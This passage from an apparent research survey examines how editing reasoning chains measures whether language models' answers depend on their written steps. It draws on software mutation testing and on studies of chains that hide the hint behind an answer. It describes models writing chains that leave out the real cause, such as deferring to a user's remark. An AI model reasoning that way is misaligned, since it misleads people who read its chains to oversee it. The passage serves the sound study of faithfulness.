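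When Mittal and Arike ran the judges on the original steps, DeepSeek also flagged 29.6% of them as faulty, nearly three times the rate of the other two judges. Subtracting these false alarms moves DeepSeek from first place to last. False alarms were even more common when the judges had to find the faulty step in a whole chain. The judges reported an error in 88% to 94% of the faulty chains, but also in 40% to 55% of the unaltered ones.

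### Copying the answer line

In experiments on the chain itself, mutants that alter the answer line are often easy to kill, because a model that copies the line will change its answer. This is largely why Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97% to 21% when Garcia corrupted the last third of finished chains. The corruption raised numbers by one, so "The answer is 8" could become "The answer is 9". A copied answer depends on the text of the chain, but the reasoning may have played no part.

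Garcia then replaced the answer line with a sentence that stated no answer, and corrupted the last third again. Accuracy fell by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%. Garcia describes this as a 19-fold reduction in the loss, from −0.760 to −0.040, on 300 matched questions. In the detailed results, however, the −0.760 comes from a sample of 100 questions, and only the −0.040 comes from the 300. The conclusion still holds because the 95% confidence intervals are far apart (a loss of 67 to 84 points with the answer line, and of 1 to 7 points without it), but the factor of 19 is very imprecise.

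Without the answer line, corrupting the first, middle and last thirds of the chain lowered the score by only 1.7, 6.3 and 4.0 points respectively. The model may still have used the steps, since it could have recovered the result from the two thirds left intact.

The pattern was different on Garcia's 60 harder questions, whose chains never had an answer line. Corrupting the first third cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third cut it only to 70%. The opening steps of these chains extract the necessary quantities, so the different pattern may reflect how the chains are built as well as the missing answer line.

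### Crossing the steps with the answer line

Garcia varied the steps and the answer line separately in a further experiment. For the question about Ana's pens, the steps would be either "4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8." or a corrupted version, and the answer line would be either "The answer is 8." or "The answer is 9." Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B 300 school math questions in each of the four combinations. The table shows the model's accuracy.

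| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Wrong steps | 0.95 | 0.02 |

When the answer line was correct, wrong steps hardly affected the model's accuracy. When the line was wrong, the model gave the planted wrong answer in 56% of cases even if every step was correct, and in 95% if the steps were wrong too. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. With a correct answer line, its accuracy was 1.00 with correct steps and 0.99 with wrong ones. With a wrong line, these fell to 0.35 and 0.05.

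Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the steps, whose effect the paper puts at 1 to 5 points. This estimate holds only when the answer line is correct. When the line was wrong, correct steps raised the 3B model's accuracy from 2% to 40%. The steps and the line can each partly make up for errors in the other, so an experiment that corrupts the steps but leaves a correct line in place will greatly underestimate how much a model can use the steps.

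The position of the planted answer also matters. Qwen 2.5-7B followed a wrong answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the reasoning chain, but only 2% when Garcia moved it to a header above the question.

The results above concern how a model reads a finished chain. Garcia also tested Qwen 2.5-3B while it wrote its own chains, stopping it after each step to ask for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three, and 56% after the full chain, so it evidently needed its steps to arrive at an answer. But when Garcia took the chains that had reached the correct answer and added a line stating a wrong one, the model gave that wrong answer 69% of the time. A small model can therefore depend on its reasoning while writing it and still disregard the same reasoning when reading it back.

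### Replacement sentences with effects of their own

The sentence that replaces a removed answer line can change answers by itself. Garcia first used "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." After this sentence, Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of its answer on 94 of 100 questions, and Phi-3-mini did so on 58. Qwen's accuracy dropped to 6%, and corrupting the last third of the reasoning chain raised it to 16%.

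Using the plainer sentence "The calculation above gives the result." removed most of the stray minus signs. The 7B model still scored 27% with it, compared with 61% with the answer line. Corrupting the last third again raised the model's accuracy, this time to 39%. Garcia therefore relies on the 76 questions out of 300 that the model answered correctly in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points without it. Selecting questions by their results makes the comparison cleaner, but the 76 may not be typical of the other questions.

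In a separate check on 500 questions, accuracy was 61%, 70% and 75% with three different, supposedly neutral sentences. Wording that carries no information can therefore change accuracy by 14 points. Layout can matter too. When Saffarini numbered the steps of a chain, apparent error detection rose above 95%.

How a researcher scores answers can also create false kills. On complete and correct chains, the 7B model scored 66% under exact matching and 99% when Garcia ignored minus signs. Under exact matching, an edit would count as changing the answer even if it only added or removed the answer's minus sign.

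### Larger models and Garcia's protocol

The tendency to copy a wrong answer line almost disappears in the largest model Garcia tested, Qwen 2.5-32B, which followed the planted answer on 1 of 100 questions and answered 94 correctly. Its ability to answer without the chain does not fully explain this, because it followed the wrong line only once on the 70 questions it couldn't answer from the question alone.

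Garcia also argues that corruption results no longer depend on the format at 32B, because the model scored 100% without an answer line and lost at most 2 points when any third of the chain was corrupted. This evidence is weaker, because the smaller models also lost little from corruption without the line, and the paper gives no matching figures for the 32B model with the line in place.

Size doesn't fully explain the differences either. Among models with about 14 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 followed the wrong line 6% of the time, Phi-4 30% and Qwen3 48%, though the last figure comes from a version of the test with a more forceful wrong ending. Garcia tested no commercial models, so these results don't show how the largest current ones behave. The risk is clearest for the many studies that use small open models.

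Garcia proposes requiring studies that corrupt chains to run a question-only control, report where the chains state the answer, and publish separate results for corrupting the beginning, middle and end. Studies whose chains have answer lines should also repeat the test without those lines. Repeating the test would expose a model that copies the answer line, but it wouldn't show how many answers change by chance. The replacement sentence also needs its own check.

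A researcher can avoid the problem by deleting everything after the edit and letting the model write the rest, so that no original answer line remains. Lanham and colleagues did this when they added mistakes. Garcia presents the 3B model's results as a replication of their protocol, but corrupting finished chains is a different procedure, so the results don't show that Lanham and colleagues' scores for added mistakes have the same problem.

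### Answers that change by chance

Most language models generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model gives 8 for Ana's question nine times in ten and 9 otherwise. Two unedited runs will give different answers with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. A researcher who compares one run before each edit with one run after it would find a kill rate of about 18% even if the edits had no effect.

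Researchers who apply mutation testing to neural networks have a similar problem. As *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) explains, a mutated network may give a different output only because of randomness in training. Jahangirova and Tonella proposed a statistical definition of killing in 2020, and *MuFF* (2025) recounts that DeepCrime, a mutation tool for neural networks, adopted it. The researcher trains several copies of the original network and several of the mutant, then compares their accuracy. The tests kill the mutant if

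p-value < 0.05 and effect size ≥ 0.5

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the mutation had no effect. The effect size is the difference between the two average accuracies, divided by how much accuracy typically varies between copies. It is included because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough copies. Another condition excludes mutants for which the experiment has less than an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

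Even this rule can give unstable results. *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that two people could apply it to the same mutation and reach opposite conclusions because they had trained different copies. One remedy, used in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026), is to replace the yes-or-no result with a killing probability, which is the share of trained copies that a given test kills.

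With a reasoning chain, the researcher can use repeated runs instead of trained copies. For example, the model might continue Ana's original chain and the edited chain 20 times each. If the answer is 8 in 18 of the original runs but only 6 of the edited ones, the edit clearly had an effect, even though neither version always gives the same answer.

Researchers can also make a model always choose its most likely next word, as Garcia did. Repeated runs then give the same answer, but an irrelevant change of wording may still change it. To measure this effect, researchers need control edits, such as paraphrases, that change the text but preserve its meaning.

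### Comparing content edits with control edits

The fairest comparison gives every question both a content edit, such as changing 12 to 13, and a control edit in the same place. Here are invented results for 200 questions:

| | Control edit changed the answer | Control edit did not |
|---|---|---|
| Content edit changed the answer | 10 | 50 |
| Content edit did not | 10 | 130 |

McNemar's test, which Mittal and Arike use to compare judges on the same steps, counts only the questions where the two results differ. If content made no difference, these 60 questions should split about evenly. A split of 50 to 10 would almost never happen by chance.

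Garcia uses the closely related sign test. When corrupting the last third of the chains without answer lines lowered accuracy by 4 points, 18 of the 300 questions went from right to wrong and 6 went from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. The model had originally got only 12 questions wrong, and planting errors in the chain corrected half of them, which suggests that some answers could easily change in either direction.

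A paired test can show that content matters, but not how much. For that, let r be the share of content edits after which the answer changes, leaving out equivalent edits, and let n be the same share for control edits. Let d be the share of content edits whose content would change the answer by itself. The answer stays the same only if neither the content nor an irrelevant cause changes it. If these two causes are independent, then

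1 − r = (1 − d)(1 − n)

and therefore

d = (r − n)/(1 − n)

In the invented results, r is 60/200, or 0.30, and n is 20/200, or 0.10, so d is 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. Subtracting n from r gives 0.20, which is slightly too low because the content would also have changed some of the answers that chance would have changed.

The two calculations can rank judges differently. For the judges in C²-Faith, subtraction puts DeepSeek last, but the formula puts it first, with 0.92 against 0.91 for o4-mini and 0.80 for GPT-4.1. Subtraction suits someone who is choosing a judge and wants to penalise false alarms. The formula estimates how often the planted error itself triggers the judge, which is closer to what a researcher studying dependence wants to know.

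Equivalent edits can also serve as controls. In an earlier example, the answer changed after 15 of 60 edits that altered the entailed answer (r = 0.25) and after 15 of 40 that didn't (n = 0.375), so d is negative. The experiment gives no evidence of dependence, because the edits that should have changed the answer did so less often than the edits that shouldn't have. Similarly, in the medical audit by Xu and colleagues, irrelevant facts changed more answers than reversed severity did.

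### When the correction goes wrong

Independence is a strong assumption, because any edit is probably more likely to change the answer when the model is unsure. In the invented table, for example, the content edit changed the answer on half of the questions where the control edit did, but on only 28% of the others.

Suppose half the questions are hard, with d = 0.5 and n = 0.4, and half are easy, with d = 0.1 and n = 0. The answer then changes on 70% of the hard questions and 10% of the easy ones. Pooling them gives r = 0.40 and n = 0.20, and the formula returns 0.25, although the true average of d is 0.30. Applying the formula to each group and averaging the results gives the correct 0.30. Even if independence does not hold, d lies between r − n and r, which is between 0.20 and 0.30 for the values in the table.

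These calculations also assume that random variation never reverses an answer change caused by an edit. When there are only two possible answers, a second change restores the original answer, so the formula becomes d = (r − n)/(1 − 2n), which gives 0.25 for the same figures.

The control edit also has to match the content edit in everything except meaning. A fluent paraphrase is a poor control for "4 × 3 = 13" because the false equation is unusual as well as wrong, and its unusualness alone might change the answer. If the control is less disruptive than the content edit, n will be too low and d too high.

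### Requiring the entailed answer

A stricter rule avoids much of the chance problem by counting an edit as killed only if the answer changes to the one the edited chain entails. When 12 becomes 13 in Ana's chain, an answer of 7 counts but 9 doesn't. Zhu and colleagues scored their edits to multiplication chains this way.

Random changes seldom land on one particular number, so the rule needs only a small correction when answers are open-ended. Suppose 40 of the 60 changed answers in the invented table were the entailed ones, and the control edits led to those same answers in only 1 of 200 questions. The strict kill rate is then 0.20, and chance accounts for about 0.005 of it. The correction is larger for multiple-choice questions. With four options, a random change lands on the entailed option about a third of the time, so a noise rate of 0.10 would by itself produce a strict kill rate of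 about 0.03.

A model can still satisfy the rule by copying. If it reads "The answer is 9" and answers 9, it has given the planted answer without using any of the steps, so the researcher still has to edit a step and remove the answer line. Reading the answers correctly also matters more under a strict rule. When Garcia planted wrong answer lines, Qwen 2.5-7B was scored as following them 30% of the time under exact matching and 100% when minus signs were ignored.

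The rule will miss some real dependence. In the television question from Lanham and colleagues, the model used the edited figure and got a result that wasn't among the options, so it chose another answer. A model might also read "4 × 3 = 13", write "20 − 13" and then wrongly answer 6. Both cases would count as survivors even though the model used the edited number. Researchers can find such cases by checking the next step as well as the final answer, and by reporting the strict rate next to the corrected rate for all changes.

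## Whether the score measures dependence or faithfulness

A corrected kill rate estimates how often a model's answers depend on its reasoning. Many researchers report such rates as measures of faithfulness, which is a stronger claim. Software mutation testing has a similar gap, because the score measures the share of planted errors that tests catch, while engineers care about real errors. Engineers have tested directly how well the score predicts whether tests catch real errors.

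### Mutation scores and real faults

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) used Space, a program developed at the European Space Agency, with 38 recorded real faults. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests each from a large pool and ran each suite on the faulty versions and on a tenth of the program's mutants. On average, a suite caught 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults.

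The match was much worse on seven smaller programs with hand-planted faults, where the suites caught 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the faults. The people who planted the faults had discarded about 38% of their initial candidates because too many tests caught them, so the remaining faults were unusually hard to catch. Andrews and colleagues conclude that mutants resemble real faults better than hand-planted ones do, though Space was the only program with real faults to compare.

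Equal averages show that mutants are about as hard to catch as real faults, but an engineer choosing between two suites needs to know whether the one with the higher score finds more faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real faults from five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it. If the added test also killed a mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant.

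They found such a mutant for 73% of the faults. Of the other 95 faults, 32 needed stronger or additional operators. No obvious operator would have helped with the remaining 63, most of which came from a wrong algorithm.

Code coverage explains some of this coupling, because a test that runs code no other test has reached will kill many mutants there. Such tests killed 28 new mutants on average, compared with 2 for tests that ran no new code. To control for this, Just and colleagues also compared pairs of automatically generated suites, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suite that exposed the fault had the higher mutation score with an average probability of 0.66 to 0.81, depending on the program, where 0.5 would be chance.

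They did not control for the number of tests, and a larger suite kills more mutants and finds more faults simply because it has more tests. Suppose that suites of ten tests score 0.4 or 0.5 and find 3 faults out of 10 in either case, while suites of a hundred tests score 0.8 or 0.9 and find 7 in either case. Across all the suites, higher scores go with more faults found, but among suites of the same size, the score does not predict how many faults a suite finds.

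Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, studied real faults from four C programs and five Java programs. When they controlled for test suite size, all the correlations between mutation score and fault detection became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, and the others mostly added noise to the score. Even so, the suites with the highest scores found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. Both findings can be true if most of the benefit comes near the top of the scale, as some earlier studies had found, because a correlation describes the trend over the whole range. A high mutation score is therefore a sensible target when writing tests, but a difference between two middling scores is weak evidence about real faults.

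### Accuracy as a confounding factor

For chains of thought, a model's ability to answer the question may distort scores, as suite size does in software. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) examined this with the simplest measure from Lanham and colleagues. It records how often a model gives the same answer with a full chain as with none, and frequent agreement counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. They applied it to three families of open models on the same eight question sets.

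Some very small models agreed with themselves often, which made their chains look about as unfaithful as those of much larger models. But these small models could not solve the questions and tended to pick the same letter whatever the options were. To correct for this habit, Bentham and colleagues asked each question twice without a chain, shuffling the options the second time, and computed

adjusted score = (share of answers that are the same with and without a chain) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling)

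The adjustment changed the models' ranking. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, went from a high unfaithfulness score to a low one. In a linear fit, accuracy explained 74% of the variation in the adjusted score, compared with 2.5% for the unadjusted score. Bentham and colleagues doubt that such a score measures faithfulness, because a model can solve more problems without describing its reasoning less truthfully.

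However, the formula creates part of that correlation. Suppose two models always give the same answer to four-option questions with and without a chain, so both score 1 before the adjustment. One always picks A, so shuffling never changes its letter, and its adjusted score is 1/1, or 1. The other always picks the right answer, which keeps its letter in a quarter of shuffles, so its adjusted score is 1/0.25, or 4. The adjustment raises only the accurate model's score. Bentham and colleagues are right that a habit of picking one letter can look like an unused chain, but the 74% is weaker evidence than it seems that the original measure was really measuring accuracy.

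### Explanations of known status

A more direct approach is to apply each test to explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava made pairs of such explanations for *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by editing a model's knowledge. For example, if one copy of the model is edited to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital, both should answer no to the question "Is Paris the capital of France?" The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful to the first copy but not to the second.

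The same idea works for counting. Asked how many of a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit are fruits, a normal model answers 2. A model that has learned that countertops are fruits and grapes are furniture also answers 2, for different reasons. Zaman and Srivastava call a test diagnostic if it tends to give the faithful explanation the higher score:

D(F) = (1/|Z|) × Σ 1[F(u) > F(v)]

Here F is the test, and Z is the set of pairs, each with a faithful explanation u and an unfaithful one v. The term in square brackets is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so D is the share of pairs that the test ranks correctly. In the main experiments, the researchers made each edit by stating the new fact in the prompt and used prepared explanations instead of the model's own. The table gives D for the four tests from 2023.

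| Task and model | Early answering | Filler tokens | Adding mistakes | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.752 | 0.824 | 0.493 | 0.561 |
| Fact checking, Gemma 2 9B | 0.416 | 0.280 | 0.405 | 0.563 |
| Analogies, Qwen | 0.501 | 0.554 | 0.580 | 0.561 |
| Analogies, Gemma | 0.300 | 0.551 | 0.599 | 0.509 |
| Counting, Qwen | 0.468 | 0.432 | 0.579 | 0.609 |
| Counting, Gemma | 0.286 | 0.266 | 0.417 | 0.581 |
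| Several facts combined, Qwen | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.440 | 0.510 |
| Several facts combined, Gemma | 0.465 | 0.470 | 0.550 | 0.535 |

Choosing at random would give about 0.5. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test. It beat chance significantly in five of the eight rows, though never by much. The filler test did well on fact checking with one model and very badly with the other. No test significantly beat chance when the explanation had to combine several facts.

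These figures come from continuous versions of the tests, which measure how far an edit moves the probability of the answer. The yes-or-no versions scored far lower. With Qwen on fact checking, the filler test fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Zaman and Srivastava recommend continuous scores, which do preserve more information, but the formula for D exaggerates the difference. If replacing either explanation with dots leaves the answer at "no", the two explanations tie, and D counts a tie as a failure. A test that tied on every pair would get 0 without ever ranking the wrong explanation higher, whereas counting each tie as half a success would give it 0.5.

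The explanations' status as faithful or unfaithful is also less certain than it sounds. If an edit worked, the model should assign a higher probability to the explanation that fits its new knowledge than to the other one. It did so for nearly all pairs in the fact-checking task but fewer than half in the analogy task, where the edits contradicted well-known facts about capitals.

A model that has just read that Berlin is the capital of France can answer the question about Paris without any explanation. A perfect test of dependence might therefore find that the answer depends on neither explanation, and the framework would count that result as a failure. The low scores in the table are good evidence that these tests don't measure faithfulness, but much weaker evidence about how well they measure dependence.

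### Comparing scores with human labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* provides model-written reasoning chains with human labels. Two experts in language model reasoning judged over several rounds whether each chain was faithful. For each unfaithful chain, they also recorded whether the reasoning was post-hoc or spurious and which steps were responsible.

In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi compared these labels with several automatic scores. One deletes each step of a chain in turn:

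score = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|

T is the number of steps, a is the model's answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to that answer. A high score means the answer depends on many of the steps. The comparison with the labels uses the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful chain scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Just and colleagues found the same kind of probability to be 0.66 to 0.81 for mutation scores.

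Step removal had an AUROC of 0.349, so faithful chains usually scored lower than unfaithful ones, the opposite of what the score is meant to show. Labelling a chain unfaithful whenever its answer was wrong gave 0.696. That isn't a usable method, because it requires knowing the right answer, but it did at least as well as every automatic score tested. Only a language model that read and judged the chains did better, with 0.782.

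Because correctness predicted the labels so well, Angdembay and colleagues separated chains with right answers from chains with wrong answers, much as Papadakis and colleagues held suite size fixed.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chains labelled faithful | 682 | 281 |
| Chains labelled unfaithful | 107 | 233 |
| Average step-removal score, faithful chains | 0.230 | 0.371 |
| Average step-removal score, unfaithful chains | 0.405 | 0.397 |
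| AUROC of step removal | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| AUROC of the language model judge | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The counts and the judge's results cover four models, but the step-removal figures cover only two. About 45% of the chains with wrong answers were labeled unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers. Step removal was close to chance among wrong answers but still clearly inverted among right answers, so correctness can't fully explain the inversion.

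Angdembay and colleagues propose that the score measures how strongly the answer depends on the text. In their account, a model that solved the problem can work out a deleted step again, so its faithful chain gets a low score. A chain that justifies an answer chosen in advance gets a high score because it is so closely tied to that answer that the model can't recover when a step is deleted.

The first half of this account fits the evidence on deleted steps. The second half is harder to accept, because a model that had settled on its answer before writing should be able to keep it when a step is deleted. The model's uncertainty may explain the pattern better. If the chains labelled unfaithful come mostly from questions on which the model is unsure, any disturbance will move its probabilities more. Because the score takes absolute values and has no control edits, all of that movement counts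 as dependence. Paraphrasing each step as well as deleting it would show how much of the score comes from uncertainty.

The inversion appeared again when Angdembay and colleagues produced the labels by experiment. They repeated problems that a model had got wrong, adding a remark such as "I think the answer is B", where B was correct. If the model switched to B and its chain didn't mention the remark, they labelled the chain as dependent on the hint. Step removal had an AUROC of 0.389 for one model and 0.251 for the other.

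This support is only partly independent. The comparison chains came from problems that the model had solved on the first attempt, so low scores were expected there, as the researchers acknowledge. Chance also affects the labels. On a fresh attempt without a hint, the models solved 59% of the problems in the hinted group, so many of the switches might have happened without the hint.

### What the labels can and cannot settle

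Human annotators label a chain by reading its text. An expert can see that a step doesn't support the conclusion, but not whether the model used the step, and adding more annotators would not fix this. If Ana's model took its 8 straight from the question and then wrote "4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8", an expert would find no flaw in the chain. The annotators probably also knew which answers were right, which may have made them more suspicious of chains that ended in wrong ones. Angdembay and colleagues raise this possibility. The language model judge may have succeeded partly because it read the same text for the same signs as the annotators.

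An AUROC of 0.349 therefore shows that step removal and expert judgement disagree, but not which is closer to what happened inside the model. The result also comes from deleting steps, not corrupting them. Angdembay and colleagues did corrupt the premise that later steps relied on most, which separated the two groups only weakly. But they checked only whether the answer stayed the same, not whether it changed to the one the corrupted chain entailed.

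Unfaithful chains made on purpose may not resemble those that occur naturally, a problem Andrews and colleagues also found with hand-planted faults. Angdembay and colleagues gave seven open models the correct answer and told them to justify it, then trained classifiers on the models' internal activations to distinguish these chains from ordinary solutions. The classifiers succeeded in all seven models but did not reliably beat chance on chains that experts had labelled. Classifiers trained on the hinted chains did slightly better in one case, with an average AUROC of 0.616 for Llama on chains with wrong answers, but the same procedure failed with Qwen. A check that catches every unfaithful chain made on purpose may therefore miss those that models produce without being told to.

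### Small models trained with noise

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training a model from scratch, so that they control what it has to learn. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small three-layer models on arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. A typical example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

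The first part is the question, the middle part is the reasoning and the last number is the answer. In some training examples, the researchers replaced the 18 with a random number but kept the correct answer. They also corrupted some of the questions. By varying the two kinds of noise, they could make either the question or the written step the better guide to the answer.

They define two extremes, stepwise and skip-step reasoning. In stepwise reasoning, the model's answer always follows from the written step, even if the step contradicts the question. In skip-step reasoning, the answer always follows from the question, whatever the step contains. To see which one a trained model had learned, they replaced the number in the step with a random one and recorded how often the answer stayed the same.

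When the steps contained little noise, editing them almost always changed the answer. Above a noise level that depended on how noisy the questions were, the edits soon had little effect. Models trained without noise also followed the step, although working directly from the question would have been just as accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since answering from the step takes one operation instead of the two needed to answer from the question.

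They also measured how often a wrong step came before a right answer in unedited chains. This rate also stayed near zero at low noise and rose sharply beyond a threshold. The agreement is good evidence that editing a step can reveal how a model uses its own steps. But these models could rely only on the question and one written step, so showing that the answer depended on the step was nearly enough to show that the chain was faithful. A large model answering Ana's question might also be influenced by a remark from the user or by something it learned in training.

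### Hints that the chain does not mention

In tests with hints, many papers call a chain unfaithful if the hint changes the answer and the chain doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that affected an answer.

The hints were of three kinds: a statement that a Stanford professor favours an option, an answer given in the question's metadata, and black squares that mark an option. In three small open models, at least 80% of the switched answers came with a chain of thought that did not mention the hint. Yet replacing these chains with dots changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. Two common tests of faithfulness therefore gave opposite results on the same chains.

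Next they separated two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Let P be the probability of the hinted answer, averaged over many questions:

direct effect = P(hinted question, original chain) − P(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = P(original question, hinted chain) − P(original question, original chain)

The hinted chain is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. In the earlier example, the user's remark that Ana gets 9 dollars back led the model to write "4 × 3 = 11. 20 − 11 = 9." With the original question and chain, the probability of answering 9 might be 0.02. Adding the remark but keeping the original chain might raise it to 0.10, a direct effect of 0.08. Removing the remark but using the hinted chain might give 0.90, an indirect effect of 0.88. Most of the remark's influence would then pass through a chain that never mentions it.

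With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three question sets. Results were more mixed for larger models. For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the chain worked against the hint. The main conclusion is convincing, but the estimated effect may be too large. Some chains state an answer outright, and a model that copies that answer line, as Garcia's small models did, would show an indirect effect even if it ignored the reasoning steps.

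Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They had each model answer the same hinted question 128 times and estimated the probability that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. For Gemma and the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 0.9 with 16 chains. They take its steady rise with k as a sign that the chains were merely incomplete, but it would rise for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. Someone supervising a model usually reads only one chain, and a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would still reach 0.89 with 16.

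The language model that detected mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Its false alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on chains without hint words, and those results held.

Whether an omission makes a chain unfaithful or just incomplete depends on what is left out. A chain for Ana's question needn't explain how the model recognised the word "pens". But a chain that leaves out the remark behind the 11 is unfaithful, because it misleads the reader about why the answer is 9. Zaman and Srivastava are still right that such a chain helps determine the answer rather than just justifying a decision already made.

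### Measuring the flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to measure faithfulness without designing a hint for every task. They want the information that determines the answer to pass from the prompt to the chain, and from the chain to the answer. This gives three conditions. The chain is sufficient if someone who sees only the chain can predict the answer. It is complete if also seeing the prompt would not improve that prediction. It is necessary if changing the chain changes the answer.

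Completeness is a useful addition because edits to the chain can't reveal influences that bypass it. But Ana's chain with the 11 can still meet all three conditions. "4 × 3 = 11. 20 − 11 = 9" is enough to predict 9, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the 11 changes the answer. The chain can meet the conditions without disclosing where the 11 came from, because they only require the influence to pass through the text.

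To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on difficult science questions, using only cases where a hint had changed the answer. According to four language model judges, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of its reasoning chains and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. One measure of necessity hides the chain from the model and calculates how far its answer probabilities move. It ranked the two models in the wrong order, because Qwen3-8B appeared to depend less on its chain. A second measure, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the representation of each word, ranked them correctly.

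Hiding the chain may have produced the wrong ranking because, like step removal, it can give low scores to the chains a reader should trust most. Suppose a model writes, "The user thinks she gets 9, so I will answer 9." This chain is open about the hint, but if a researcher hides it, the user's remark is still in the prompt and the model can still answer 9, so the chain seems unnecessary. The second measure's success is modest evidence, because any measure has an even chance of ranking two models correctly by luck.

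### What dependence can establish about faithfulness

Ana's question gives an example of each way in which dependence and faithfulness can combine.

| | The answer depends on the chain | The answer does not depend on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| The chain gives the real reasons | The model writes "4 × 3 = 12" and subtracts the 12 it wrote | The model works out 12 and 8 internally, then writes down the same steps |
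| The chain leaves out a real reason | The model writes "4 × 3 = 11" to agree with the user, then subtracts the 11 | The model settles on 9 to agree with the user, then writes steps that lead to 9 |

Editing the chain can separate the two columns, and adding or removing a hint can help to separate the two rows, but neither experiment can do both. A single faithfulness score based on edits is therefore misleading, even if every edit is sound, every equivalent edit has been removed and the rate is corrected for chance. With those controls, the score is a good measure of dependence, and researchers should report it as one.

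A low score doesn't show that a chain is unfaithful, but it removes one reason to trust the chain, since the model could have written something else and given the same answer. A high score, with answers that change to the value the mutated steps entail, rules out one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model ignores its written steps, but it doesn't show why the model wrote them.

Researchers can investigate that by asking Ana's question with and without the user's remark and comparing the first line of the chain. If the remark turns "4 × 3 = 12" into "4 × 3 = 11", it influenced that step. If changing the 11 then changes the answer, the remark influenced the answer through that step. Together, the two results reveal a cause that does not appear in the chain, but only if the researcher thought to vary it. Hints are convenient to test because the researcher knows exactly what they are, whereas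 a bias learned in training does not come from a sentence in the prompt that the researcher could remove.

Dependence is useful even when the reasoning doesn't disclose what influenced the answer. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, an undisclosed influence usually has to change that reasoning to change the answer. In arithmetic, this leaves a visible error such as "4 × 3 = 11", which anyone who checks the steps will catch without knowing about the influence. In a medical or legal judgement, the influence might only make the model give one consideration more weight than another, and a reader could check every step without finding anything wrong.

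## When a set of edits is enough, and what a result then supports

A researcher could keep making new edits to Ana's chain forever, so at some point they have to stop and report a result. Software engineers have the same problem with tests, and they call a rule for when testing may stop a test adequacy criterion.

### Rules for when to stop

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that tests can show that a program has no errors if the rule for choosing the tests is reliable and valid. A rule is reliable if a program that passes one test suite satisfying the rule would pass every such suite. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one suite satisfying the rule reveals it. Suppose a program passes a suite that satisfies such a rule but still contains an error. Because the rule is valid, some other suite satisfying it must reveal the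 error. But because the rule is reliable, the program must pass that suite too, which is a contradiction, so the program has no error.

The museum mutant with "<=", which undercharges 12-year-olds, shows that a rule can be valid or reliable without being both. The rule "test one visitor under 12 and one aged 12 or over" is valid because the ages 8 and 12 satisfy it and expose the error. It isn't reliable, because the ages 8 and 30 also satisfy it but miss the error. The rule "test the ages 8 and 30" is reliable because only one suite satisfies it, but it isn't valid because that suite misses the error.

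Zhu, Hall and May (1997) recount in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that researchers soon found that no computable rule meets both requirements, and turned to approximations. The paper defines adequacy in two ways, as a stopping rule and as a measurement. A stopping rule takes a program, its specification and a set of tests, and returns true or false. A measurement returns a number from 0 to 1, and an engineer can turn it into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold. The mutation score is a measurement of this kind.

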